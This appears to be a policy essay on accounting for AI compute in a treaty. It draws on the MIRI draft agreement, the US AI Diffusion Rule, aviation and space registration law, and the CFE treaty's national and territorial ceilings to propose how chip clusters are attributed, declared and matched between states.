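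1. the state that the host and operator states have named in a filed agreement;
2. the home state of a customer that has reserved more than half of the cluster for at least a year;
3. the home state of whoever holds a majority of the votes in the operator, through however many subsidiaries;
4. the host state.

The extended hub from the first section is a hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents in Saudi Arabia that an American company runs under French law. With no filed agreement and no dominant customer, it counts against the United States under the third test. If the French government reserves 70% of the hall for three years, it counts against France under the second test. If an American and an Emirati company run it as equal partners and nobody has a large reservation, none of the first three tests gives an answer, and it counts against Saudi Arabia. None of these results depends on French law,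 so the tests avoid the problem with virtual hubs, where many foreign laws can apply to the same chips.

For the list to work, each test must identify one state or none, and the last must always identify one. Location should be the last test because every cluster is somewhere, though clusters at sea or in orbit would need a special clause. If location came first, it would settle every case and the other three tests would never be used.

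The list should also skip states that have not joined. Otherwise a test could assign chips to a non-member, and they would go uncounted. Suppose H and B join the agreement but A does not. A plain operator rule would miss the 350 thousand chips that A runs abroad. A list that skips non-members would move on to location and count 300 thousand of them against H and 50 thousand against B. H may object, but it can still turn A's companies away.

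A drawback of ordered tests is that a cluster moves from one state's total to another's when the deciding facts change. The hall in Saudi Arabia would move from France's total to that of the United States on the day the French reservation ended. A longer list of tests also gives operators more facts to arrange in their favour. A drafter who mistrusts the members' records would do better with a short list, or with territory as the only test.

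### "Within their jurisdiction"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty on AI, does not specify which one state a cluster counts against. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until someone can do it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring.

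The main duty on chips is in Article V, under which each party "ensures that within their jurisdiction" every covered chip cluster is in a facility declared to the agreement's technical body. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or the matching amount of memory. Article II defines twenty terms, including "H100-equivalent" and "covered chip cluster", but not "jurisdiction". An earlier web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same wording in Article V and also leaves "jurisdiction" undefined. Its drafters say there that they are not well versed in international law.

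Other articles don't settle the meaning:

- In Article I, parties prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can reach beyond borders.
- In Article IV, each party answers for training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". That could cover a company wherever its chips are.
- In Article X, the nation where a suspected site stands has to give inspectors access, and the yearly limit of 20 inspections applies to each party's territory.

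The commentary on Article VIII, which restricts research, comes closest to addressing the problem. It describes a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each state to be responsible for preventing its own part of the activity. That works for a ban, which all three states can enforce, but it doesn't determine which state the chips count against.

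The American-run hub in Saudi Arabia under French law has 13,155 H100-equivalents, more than 800 times the Article V threshold. Under that article, Saudi Arabia, France and the United States could each treat the hub as within their jurisdiction, or argue in good faith that the duty falls on one of the others. Parties would submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would give the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and how they are connected. It would not have to name the operator or the state against which the chips count.

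Inspections raise a more practical difficulty. If the suspected site were a private hub run by a foreign government, Article X would give Saudi Arabia 24 hours to let the inspectors in, but under the Saudi draft law, Saudi officials could not normally enter the hub themselves. The foreign government would control access, yet the paragraph of Article X that sets the deadline places no duty on it. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, and either state could claim to be that party.

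How much it matters to count a cluster against only one state depends on the agreement's purpose. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose limits the size of training runs and sets no national ceilings on compute, so listing a cluster on two registers does no harm. A cluster missing from every register, however, could hide training that the agreement forbids. Both errors would harm an agreement with national ceilings.

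The commentary on Article X quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections in a state's territory "or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. Similar wording in Article V would make it much harder for all states to disclaim the same hub. It would also make more states responsible for that hub at once, so it suits a duty to declare and inspect better than a national total.

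### One register for each aircraft

Aviation already has a single-state rule. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17) and cannot be validly registered in more than one state (Article 18). Owners may move an aircraft from one register to another. Each state sets its own conditions for registration, so the convention does not determine which state an aircraft should belong to.

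The state of registry must certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, license its crew and radio, and make sure that it follows the rules of the air wherever it goes. This was manageable when airlines mostly owned their aircraft and registered them at home, but leasing made it awkward. If an Irish company owns an aircraft, registers it in Ireland and leases it to an airline in Brazil, Irish officials have to supervise one that may never land in Ireland.

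Article 83 bis, adopted in 1980 and in force since 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties, by agreement, to another member state where the aircraft's operator has its principal place of business. The transfer can cover some or all of the duties on the rules of the air (Article 12), radio licences (Article 30), airworthiness certificates (Article 31) and crew licences (Article 32(a)). The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. Third states have to respect the transfer only after the agreement has been registered with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and published, or after one of the two states has told them directly. The aircraft's nationality stays the same.

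A compute agreement could copy this separation. A cluster would stay in one state's total, and that state could transfer particular duties, such as admitting inspectors or checking serial numbers, to a state better placed to perform them. An American-run cluster in Malaysia could count against the United States while Malaysia handled inspections. The transfer would have no effect on other members until they had been told of it, so they would know whom to ask.

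The analogy is limited because states like to have aircraft on their registers. Registration brings fees and business, and no treaty caps the number of aircraft. Aviation therefore has little experience of states trying to refuse an entry, which a compute ceiling would encourage because a state under one would prefer to have clusters on another state's register.

Aviation has had cases of double registration. In early 2022 Russian airlines were flying more than 700 leased aircraft registered in Bermuda, a British territory, under an Article 83 bis arrangement that gave Russia part of the supervision. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions prevented Bermuda from doing its share, and in March it suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. Russia responded with a law that let airlines enter leased aircraft in the Russian register, and it registered hundreds of them without waiting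 for the foreign registers to remove them. ICAO's member states condemned this later that year, but the aircraft kept flying inside Russia. The rule that an aircraft can be registered in only one state had worked for decades, but it failed when the state that physically held the aircraft ignored it.

### One registering state for each space object

The Registration Convention, which came into force in 1976, allows a space object to have more than one "launching state," but Article II requires those states to decide together which of them will register it. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for or otherwise procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a Japanese company buys a launch from an American company in Florida, both Japan and the United States can qualify. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the registering state keeps jurisdiction and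 control over the object.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, states that jointly launch a space object, including those that don't register it, are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The states may agree among themselves how to share the cost. A compute agreement could similarly count a cluster in one state's total while holding both the host and the operator state responsible if someone hides it.

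Article II is close to the "named state" rule in the table and shows how that rule can fail. It sets no deadline for the choice and names no state if the claimants do not agree. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that the state providing the launch site contact the other possible launching states to settle the choice, but the recommendation is not binding.

Selling or handing over a satellite in orbit causes more trouble, because only a launching state can register it. In the early 2000s, the Netherlands accepted that it had jurisdiction and control over satellites operated by the Dutch company New Skies, but maintained that it was not a launching state and so was not the state to register them. A cluster could similarly go uncounted if its operator sold it to a company from a state that had no part in the original agreement.

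A simple rule would fix this. The host and operator states would name the responsible state by a set deadline before the chips arrive. If they miss the deadline, or if the operator changes without a new agreement, the cluster would count against the host. The host can avoid this by refusing to connect the power until an agreement is in place.

### The US AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest thing to a working compute ledger was an American rule that never fully took effect. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and set how many chips each buyer could get. Heim explained in the ChinaTalk interview that both the destination and the exporter mattered.

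The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies had essentially unrestricted access to chips, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, got none. Every other country was in the middle group and had its own allocation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed gives this allocation as 790 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American export rules use for chips. An H100 scores 15,824, so the allocation was about 49,900 H100-equivalents. According to BIS (2025), exports counted against it from 1 January 2025.

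A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" authorisation, one of two ways to get out of the country allocation. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the company's chips would then not count towards the destination country's cap. Instead, the company could place at most 7% of its AI compute in any one country of the middle group and at most 25% outside the favoured group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A company with 3 million H100-equivalents could therefore put up to 210,000 in one middle-group country, more than four times the country's own allocation.

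A company from the middle group could apply for "national" authorisation, which covered one country at a time. In Heim's example, G42, the Emirati company that wants to host digital embassies, would have needed one authorisation for the Emirates and another for Kenya. Each authorisation had its own cap, separate from the country allocation. The cap rose from 633 million units (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) in early 2025 to more than 5 billion (over 315,000) by 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count against national caps.

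An invented country in the middle group shows how the parts fitted together:

| Chips in the country | H100-equivalents | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Local firms with ordinary licences | 40,000 | The country's allocation |
| American cloud company with universal authorisation | 200,000 | The company's 7% and 25% limits |
| Local company with national authorisation | 35,000 | The company's cap for that country |
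| A university's small order | 1,500 | Nothing |
| Total | 276,500 | |

The rule avoided double counting because it counted no chip under two limits of different kinds. BIS followed something like an ordered list, looking first at the size of the order, then at the company's status and finally at the country. But the country's allocation shows 40,000 chips, while 276,500 are on its soil. Although the rule was a good way to limit exports, it was a poor guide to how much compute each country had.

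BIS also had to decide which company the headquarters test applied to. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule recognised that different parties might own the building, own the chips, provide security and use the compute. A US Census Bureau notice, *New BIS License Types*, describes universal status as an authorisation for data centres that own their computing capacity. So the rule applied the headquarters test to the chips' owner and left other conditions to cover the company renting them.

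To check that chips stayed where they should, BIS planned to require a count of them twice a year and reserved the right to inspect sites. It was also interested in measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves the chip is nearby.

The United States alone wrote the rule's categories, granted the authorisations and kept the ledger, so no second government could classify the same company differently. No treaty will have that advantage. The rule also relied on American chip technology for its leverage, whereas a treaty would have to count Chinese chips too.

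The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of its requirements. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and argued that it would have stifled American innovation. BIS promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) found no timeline for it and no indication of its content.

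In the short term, the United States issued guidance to companies and made deals with individual governments. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) describes three new documents that gave exporters more responsibility for ensuring that their chips and services did not help American adversaries. Egan reports that the agreement announced with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100, each year's imports would be ten times the old country allocation.

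The licensing rule of 16 November 2026, which covers five countries, is the closest thing to a successor so far. It keeps the old combination of destination and headquarters, but the published accounts mention no country allocations. An exporter can work out whether it needs a licence, but the chip no longer counts against a national total.

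## Two ceilings: one for the place, one for the operator

An agreement can count every cluster on both a territorial ledger, against the state where the chips are located, and a national ledger, against the state whose company or government runs them. Each state has a ceiling on each ledger. If an American company runs 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, all 50,000 count toward both Malaysia's territorial ceiling and the American national ceiling.

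Listing a cluster in both ledgers is not double counting, because nobody adds the two ledgers together. If every state joins, both ledgers have the same total, as the rows and columns did in the three-state example, and any gap between them points to a mistake. An enclave's guest state gets an entry only if it also runs the chips. The American-run hall in Saudi Arabia under French law would add 13,155 H100-equivalents to the Saudi territorial ledger, 13,155 to the American national ledger and nothing to either French ledger.

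Governments have negotiated this design in detail once, for tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe.

### From two blocs to thirty states

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990 to make a surprise attack harder. It covered tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, with further limits for particular zones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each state also declared a maximum for its own holdings, and allies could change these maximums as long as the alliance stayed within its total.

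The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty came into force. The Soviet successor states divided up the Soviet share, but the bloc limits stayed. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the Warsaw Pact's limit, so NATO grew without using up any more of its own. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, deeper reform became urgent when NATO decided in December 1996 to open accession talks.

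In July 1997 the treaty's members agreed on the outline of a replacement. Under the *Decision Adopted by the States Parties* (1997), national ceilings would replace the bloc limits, and forces stationed abroad would count against the state that sent them. Territorial ceilings would cover all the equipment in a country, including foreign equipment. The full text followed in November 1999 as the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999). (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which hosted the negotiations.)

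Every tank in the area had to count against some state's national ceiling. Losing control of some of its weapons did not by itself release a state from its obligations, which probably mattered most in breakaway regions. The national ceilings added up to 35,574 tanks, down from the 40,000 that the two blocs had been allowed. The territorial ceilings added up to 36,217, so they allowed slightly more tanks in the area than the states could own in total.

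### An American unit in Germany and Poland

Germany's national ceiling was 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling 4,704, so it could host 1,260 foreign tanks even with all its own permitted tanks at home. Luxembourg's national ceiling was 0 and its territorial ceiling 143, so it could host tanks while owning none. Poland's ceilings were both 1,730, so it could host foreign tanks permanently only by keeping fewer than 1,730 of its own. The two ceilings were equal for only 21 of the 28 states with territorial ceilings, although NTI describes them as equal for every state. The other seven, including Germany and Luxembourg, were all long-standing NATO members. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 and no territorial ceiling, because its homeland lay outside the treaty's area.

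The table shows invented tank movements under these real ceilings. At the start, Germany has 2,400 tanks, all at home, and hosts 600 American ones. Poland has 1,650 of its own.

| Tanks after each move | Germany, national (ceiling 3,444) | Germany, territorial (4,704) | US, national (1,812) | Poland, national (1,730) | Poland, territorial (1,730) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,400 | 3,000 | 600 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
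| 100 American tanks arrive in Germany from the US | 2,400 | 3,100 | 700 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| The same 100 move on to Poland | 2,400 | 3,000 | 700 | 1,650 | 1,750 |
| 100 German tanks join them | 2,400 | 2,900 | 700 | 1,650 | 1,850 |

The American national ledger changes only when tanks enter or leave Europe. Moving them from Germany to Poland changes only the territorial ledgers. At every step, the three national entries have the same total as the two territorial ones, and at the end that total is 4,750. After the last move, Poland is 120 tanks over its territorial ceiling, although no state has exceeded its national ceiling.

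Poland could deal with the surplus by getting rid of 120 of its own tanks. It could also raise its territorial ceiling if another state lowered its ceiling by the same amount. In any five-year period, a state could raise a tank ceiling by 40 tanks or 20%, whichever was more, but not by more than 150 tanks unless every other member agreed. Poland's third option was to treat the surplus as temporary.

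### Consent, notice and temporary surpluses

Foreign equipment needed the host's explicit consent, given in advance and still in effect, unless a UN Security Council resolution authorised its presence. If a host had fewer tanks of its own than its territorial ceiling allowed, it had to tell all the other members how much of the difference, its "headroom", each foreign state could use, from what date and for how long. It could not promise the same headroom twice. Germany's headroom in the first row of the table is 2,304 tanks, so if it had promised 1,500 to the Americans and 500 to the British, it would have had 304 left to offer.

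Four times a year, each state had to tell the others how many of its tanks were in each country, and each host had to report how many foreign tanks were on its territory. Changes of 30 tanks or more required a notice within five working days.

A host could exceed its territorial ceiling for an exercise or a temporary deployment by up to 153 tanks, or by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. States on Europe's northern and southern flanks were always limited to 153. If the excess was more than 153 tanks, the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's documents, had to call a conference within seven days, where the host and the sending state would explain it. Peacekeeping forces were exempt, and so were tanks passing through a country for no more than 21 days. An exercise that kept a host over its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment, but, as NTI notes, nobody defined "temporary".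 A state could probably have kept a surplus in place for years as long as it kept filing the updates.

### Why the adapted treaty never took effect

All 30 members had to ratify the new text before it could enter into force. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan did so. Ukraine also ratified it but never deposited its ratification, so it did not count. The NATO members did not ratify it because of Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova.

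At the Istanbul summit where the members signed the text, Russia agreed to withdraw from Moldova and to reduce its forces in Georgia. Two days before the signing, Georgia had granted Russia a right of "temporary deployment" at its bases in Batumi and Akhalkalaki, with the terms of withdrawal to be negotiated during 2000 (*Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999)). NATO members refused to ratify until Russian forces had also left Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russia replied that its Istanbul promises were political rather than legal, and that they were a matter for Russia, Moldova and Georgia, not NATO.

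The dispute was mostly about the rule that foreign forces need the host's consent, not about the ceilings, although Russia also wanted lower totals for the enlarged NATO and an end to the special limits on its own flanks. The consent rule gave Moldova and Georgia a good legal argument but no way to make Russian soldiers leave. Lachowski (2009), in *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, blamed Russia for ignoring its commitments, the United States for using the treaty as a pawn, and the European allies for going along with Washington. Because ratification had to be unanimous, the quarrel also left the obsolete bloc limits in place for everyone else.

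Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007. NATO members kept to it for four more years, then stopped sharing data with Russia. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced a suspension within hours, saying it could not keep observing a treaty that Russia did not (TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout*). In September 2026 Ukraine suspended a 1996 document that had limited its forces in the Odesa region to 400 tanks, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* (2026).

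The two-ledger design therefore has a complete legal text but no operating record. Thirty governments were able to agree on the counting rules, but it is unknown whether those rules would have worked in a crisis.

### What a host would consent to

A compute agreement could copy the headroom notice almost word for word. The host would file the operator's name, the site, an end date, the maximum number of H100-equivalents it permits there, and the state that will count them in its national ledger.

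The figure has to be capacity, not floor space. If the operator of the Saudi hall replaced its 10,000 A100s with the same number of H200s, the hall's capacity would rise 52%, from 13,155 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, without a new building or any extra chips. An enclave agreement settles whose law applies but need not state how much compute the host is agreeing to, so the host would need to file the capacity separately.

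The operator state would have to sign as well. Governments decide where their tanks go, but a company can build in Malaysia without asking Washington, so permits that Malaysia issued could fill up the United States' national ledger. A countersignature would also settle early which state controls the operator. If the claimants disagree, the national ledger still needs an ordered list of tests like the one in the previous section.

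A host can also withdraw its consent, and the tank treaty's wording was loose on this point. The ceiling covered foreign equipment that the host "permits to be present", while the quarterly reports covered equipment "actually present". Russian tanks that Moldova wanted gone would have appeared in the reports, but Moldova could have argued that they did not count against its ceiling. A compute agreement should count every chip on the host's soil, and hold the operator state responsible for any excess if the host has withdrawn consent and the operator won't leave.

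With chips the opposite problem is more likely, because a host can keep them. If Saudi Arabia seized the American-run hall, the territorial entry would not change, but 13,155 H100-equivalents would move from the American national ledger to the Saudi one. If that put Saudi Arabia over its national ceiling, the seizure would breach the compute agreement as well as being a theft.

### A small host's business

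Suppose a small state with cheap hydropower has a territorial ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its own firms run 10,000, and it has authorised 60,000 for an American company and 30,000 for a Japanese one. If a French company asks to install 20,000, the host has to refuse, even if France has plenty of room under its national ceiling. The French company then builds somewhere else, so the world ends up with just as much compute, but the host has lost a customer, tax revenue and perhaps a power plant.

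Luxembourg could accept a ceiling of 143 tanks because hosting tanks brings in little money. A state that depends on income from data centres would have good reason to refuse a comparable limit on chips, so the territorial ceiling needs benefits that outweigh this drawback. Two good arguments for it are that it limits how much a host could seize in a crisis and that it covers operators whose home states have not joined the agreement and so have no national ledger. The first argument is strong for a host that could use the chips it seized, such as the United Arab Emirates, but weak for one with few engineers and no AI companies.

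A reasonable compromise would be to require a territorial ledger from every host but set a territorial ceiling only for hosts above some size. In smaller hosts, clusters run from member states would be limited only by the operator state's national ceiling, while those run from non-members would have a small ceiling of their own. The agreement could also let hosts trade parts of their ceilings, as the tank treaty did by allowing one state's ceiling to rise when another's fell. But rich hosts would probably buy up these allowances, concentrating compute in the few places that worry people most.

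### Setting the two numbers

Under the 1997 decision, each state's national ceiling could start no higher than the maximum it had already declared for itself, and territorial ceilings were derived from the same figures plus stationed forces. Starting from existing numbers makes an agreement much easier to reach. With compute, it would also encourage states to build quickly, since every chip installed before the cut-off date would permanently raise a state's ceiling. Choosing a cut-off date before the talks began would avoid that, if anyone had reliable figures for that date.

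Growth is a bigger obstacle. The tank treaty let a state raise a ceiling by about a fifth in five years. World compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it about 390-fold in five years. At that pace, a host using 30% of a fixed ceiling would reach it in about a year. Compute ceilings would need scheduled increases, or each state would need a share of a world total. Shares would be hard to enforce while estimates of that total still differ by a million H100-equivalents. Negotiators could leave the ceilings fixed if they wanted to stop growth altogether, but that would be a much more ambitious agreement.

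The tank treaty also required every state's territorial ceiling to be at least as high as its national one, so that a state could always bring its whole army home. On the estimates used earlier, about 54% of world compute capacity is in the United States, and American companies run another 22% abroad. Under the same rule, a national ceiling of 76% would require an American territorial ceiling of at least 76%. That would leave room in the United States for another 22% of the world's compute, and China would object. Without the rule, American companies that lost their foreign data centres in a crisis might have no legal place to rebuild them, and the United States would object. Even without the rule, the territorial ceilings must add up to at least as much as the national ones, or there would be no place to put some of the chips that states are allowed to run.

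### Chips that work at a distance

Limiting where tanks stand limits what they can do, because a tank is a threat only near the place it could attack. But a chip in Norway can train a model for a laboratory in California. A state that has reached its territorial ceiling could therefore let its companies build clusters abroad with almost no loss of capability, until they reached the national ceiling.

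The tank treaty faced a version of this problem with aircraft and helicopters. It gave them national ceilings but no territorial ones, after the 16 NATO members stated that territorial ceilings should cover only the weapons that already had zone limits. This was probably because an aircraft can reach another base within hours. Chips are closer to aircraft than to tanks in how quickly they can be moved, which is another reason to rely mainly on the national ceiling.

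Temporary surpluses are much riskier for chips than for troops. An army that exceeds a ceiling for six weeks leaves little behind when it goes home, but a model trained in that time still exists after the extra chips have gone. In 42 days at full rated speed, the hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 calculations, nearly five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even at a third of that speed, it would pass the threshold. A compute agreement should probably allow surpluses only while an operator is replacing old chips with new ones, and only if the old ones are switched off. Chips passing through a port in crates need no exemption, because the ledgers count installed capacity.

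Adding a second ledger doesn't make the customer any more visible. The tank treaty had no rule for this, because armies don't rent out tanks by the hour. The simplest fix is to apply the test for long reservations in the ordered list. If a Chinese company's reservation of an American-run cluster in Malaysia met that test, the whole cluster would move from the American national ledger to the Chinese one and stay on Malaysia's territorial ledger.

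## Declaring clusters and matching the two declarations

If every state joins, a gap between the territorial and national ledgers shows that somebody has made a mistake, but not who made it or at which site. Finding that out requires comparing the ledgers cluster by cluster, so both must describe each cluster in the same way.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains much of what the declaration procedure needs, including a definition of a cluster, a 120-day deadline for the first register and a maximum of 90 days between updates. They call their numbers best guesses, and a compute agreement could change any of them without changing the procedure.

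### What counts as one cluster

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or they work on tasks together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building exceed this threshold, but two do not because they have exactly 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform the 10^24 calculations that their draft bans in a single training run.

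A set of chips also crosses the line if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit is meant to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small sites. The earlier version on If Anyone Builds It had no memory limit. It takes 51 A100s to cross the line by speed, but only 17 of the larger-memory version to cross it by memory. Ten H200s also cross it by memory, because each has 141 gigabytes, although they count as only 10 H100-equivalents.

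This definition works for finding clusters but not for dividing them between states. Suppose a building in Saudi Arabia contains the hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents described earlier, which an American company runs under French law. The same company runs another 6,000 in the next room under Saudi law, and a Saudi university keeps 12 H100s in a third room. Under the draft, all these chips are one cluster of 19,167 H100-equivalents, run by two operators under two legal systems.

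The simplest fix is to apply the threshold to the whole building but give each hall its own entry if its guest state, operator or controller differs from its neighbour's. The university's 12 chips then get an entry even though they would fall below the threshold on their own. This also makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster. A cluster that spans a border needs the same treatment. If halls in Norway and Sweden train one model together, each country gets an entry, and the two entries refer to each other.

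An agreement with national ceilings could set the declaration threshold much higher than 16. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think detection would become quite difficult below 100. They also consider a staged start, in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. That order suits national totals because one site of 100,000 adds as much to a total as a thousand sites of 100.

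### What each entry contains

National totals need more than the draft register's facts about the chips and their location, as the entry for the American-run hall shows.

| Field | Example | Who is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One code, which stays with the hall if the operator changes | The treaty's secretariat |
| Location | Building and hall, with a floor plan showing the boundary | Host |
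| Chips | 6,000 H100s, 10,000 A100s and 4,000 H200s, with serial numbers | Operator |
| Capacity | 13,155 H100-equivalents | Secretariat, using the agreed formula |
| Host state | Saudi Arabia | Host |
| Guest state | France | Host and guest |
| Operator | The subsidiary that runs the hall | Operator state |
| Controller | The American parent company | Operator state |
| Main customer | None with more than half of the hall for a year | Operator |
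| Status | In use | Operator |
| Reference date | 31 March | The same for every entry |

States should report chips and let the secretariat convert them to capacity, so that one formula applies to everyone. The entry lists the operator, its controller and a main customer separately because the ordered list of tests may need any of them.

The declarations include the chips' status because chips can be on order, delivered, installed, in use, switched off or destroyed, and a register should follow them through all of these stages even if only some count towards a ceiling. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working until its technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids destroying chips without oversight.

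Old chips can still help a developer hide compute. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), training methods that combine different kinds of hardware could let a developer add old, unregistered chips to new, tracked ones and exceed a compute limit without the regulator knowing.

The reference date matters more for compute than for tanks, because world compute has been growing by about 34% every 90 days. At that rate, a host's figures for January and an operator state's figures for April would differ by about a third, even if both were honest. Figures taken a week apart would differ by about 2%.

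### Why both states should declare

The natural time for the secretariat to issue a site's identifier is when the host state files its consent and the operator state countersigns. Both states then declare what is at the site. This double reporting need not cause double counting, because the declarations are meant to be compared, and separate rules in the agreement determine which totals include the chips.

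The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a similar duty. Under Article III, a state that joins has 30 days to declare the chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are in any place under its jurisdiction or control, with their precise location and a detailed inventory. It must also report any weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses in a place under that other state's jurisdiction or control, such as a military base. The article excludes these weapons from the host's own inventory, so the host reports them and the state that holds them counts them.

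That is close to what an enclave needs, and the host must report even if the other state has never joined. But the duty depends on whether the place is under foreign jurisdiction or control. A Saudi private hub would be legally protected from Saudi officials but remain Saudi territory, so lawyers could argue for years over whether it qualified. A compute agreement should make the duty depend on a fact that is easier to establish, such as whether the operator named in the register is foreign.

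Article III also covers abandoned weapons, which both the state that finds them and the state that left them must declare. Japan left large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War. By the end of 2024 China had declared 153,677 of these items and Japan 153,665, according to the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that carries out the convention (OPCW (2025)). The two totals differ by 12 items, or less than 0.01%.

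Other countries' declarations should not be expected to match as China's and Japan's do. China and Japan recover and destroy the abandoned chemical weapons together and meet regularly with OPCW staff, so their figures probably come largely from the same excavations. Four states have reported abandoned weapons on their own soil, but Japan is the only state that has reported leaving any in another country, so the other three host states' reports have no counterpart.

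Two declarations are useful as a check only if they come from different sources. If Malaysia and the United States both ask the American operator of a cluster in Malaysia for its chip list, their declarations will match even if the company is lying. The host should therefore build its declaration from customs records, electricity use and its own site visits. Neither state should see the other's figures until both have filed.

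The host's officials normally can't enter a private hub, so the host would have to rely on import papers and the electricity meter. The guest state could help by confirming the hall's boundaries and that its own law applies there. It would report no capacity unless it also ran the chips.

The secretariat also needs to keep the lists confidential, because cloud companies guard their chip numbers. It could show each government only the differences at the sites that government had declared. The OPCW has some experience with confidentiality. Eight states have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and at the request of one of them the organisation still protects that state's name, calling it only "a State Party" in its annual report.

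Late filing would be a more ordinary problem. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that sent the OPCW a declaration on the previous year's activities met the deadline. If host and operator states filed on time at that rate, independently of each other, both declarations would be on time for only about 56% of clusters.

### Matching 120,000 with 96,000

Suppose an American company runs a large data centre in Malaysia. For 31 March, Malaysia declares 120,000 H100-equivalents at the site and the United States declares 96,000. The secretariat pairs the two entries by their identifier, checks that they describe the same hall and the same operator, and then compares serial numbers.

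| H100-equivalents at the site | Malaysia's list | The US list |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in normal use | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| New H200s, installed but not yet accepted by the operator | 20,000 | 0 |
| Old A100s, retired in February | 4,000 | 0 |
| Total | 120,000 | 96,000 |

The two declarations differ because the countries used different records, not because either lied. Malaysia used customs records, which grow whenever chips arrive and don't shrink when a company switches some off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that American export records have the same weakness, since they capture cumulative shipments rather than what is at a site today. The United States used the company's own list of assets, which adds new chips only after the company has tested and accepted them.

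The parties need to decide when to start counting the 20,000 new H100-equivalents. The operator's acceptance signature matters for payment and warranties, but the chips can already run calculations during testing. At full rated speed, all 20,000 would pass the draft's 10^24 limit in about 14 hours.

Malaysia can tell roughly from the electricity meter whether the chips are running. The H100s draw about 67 megawatts at full load, before cooling, and the H200s would add 14. The older A100s are harder to check this way. There are about 12,700 of them, because each counts for less than a third of an H100, but together they would add only about 5 megawatts, which could easily be mistaken for power used by the cooling equipment.

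The secretariat first needs to establish where the A100s are. They may be in a storeroom, at a recycling plant or in another company's data centre, and there should be a different document in each case. If the secretariat finds their serial numbers at a second site, Malaysia's list is out of date and the chips are in two entries. If it can't find them anywhere, they are missing. Under the draft's rule on retired chips, they would stay in the register until someone produced a destruction certificate.

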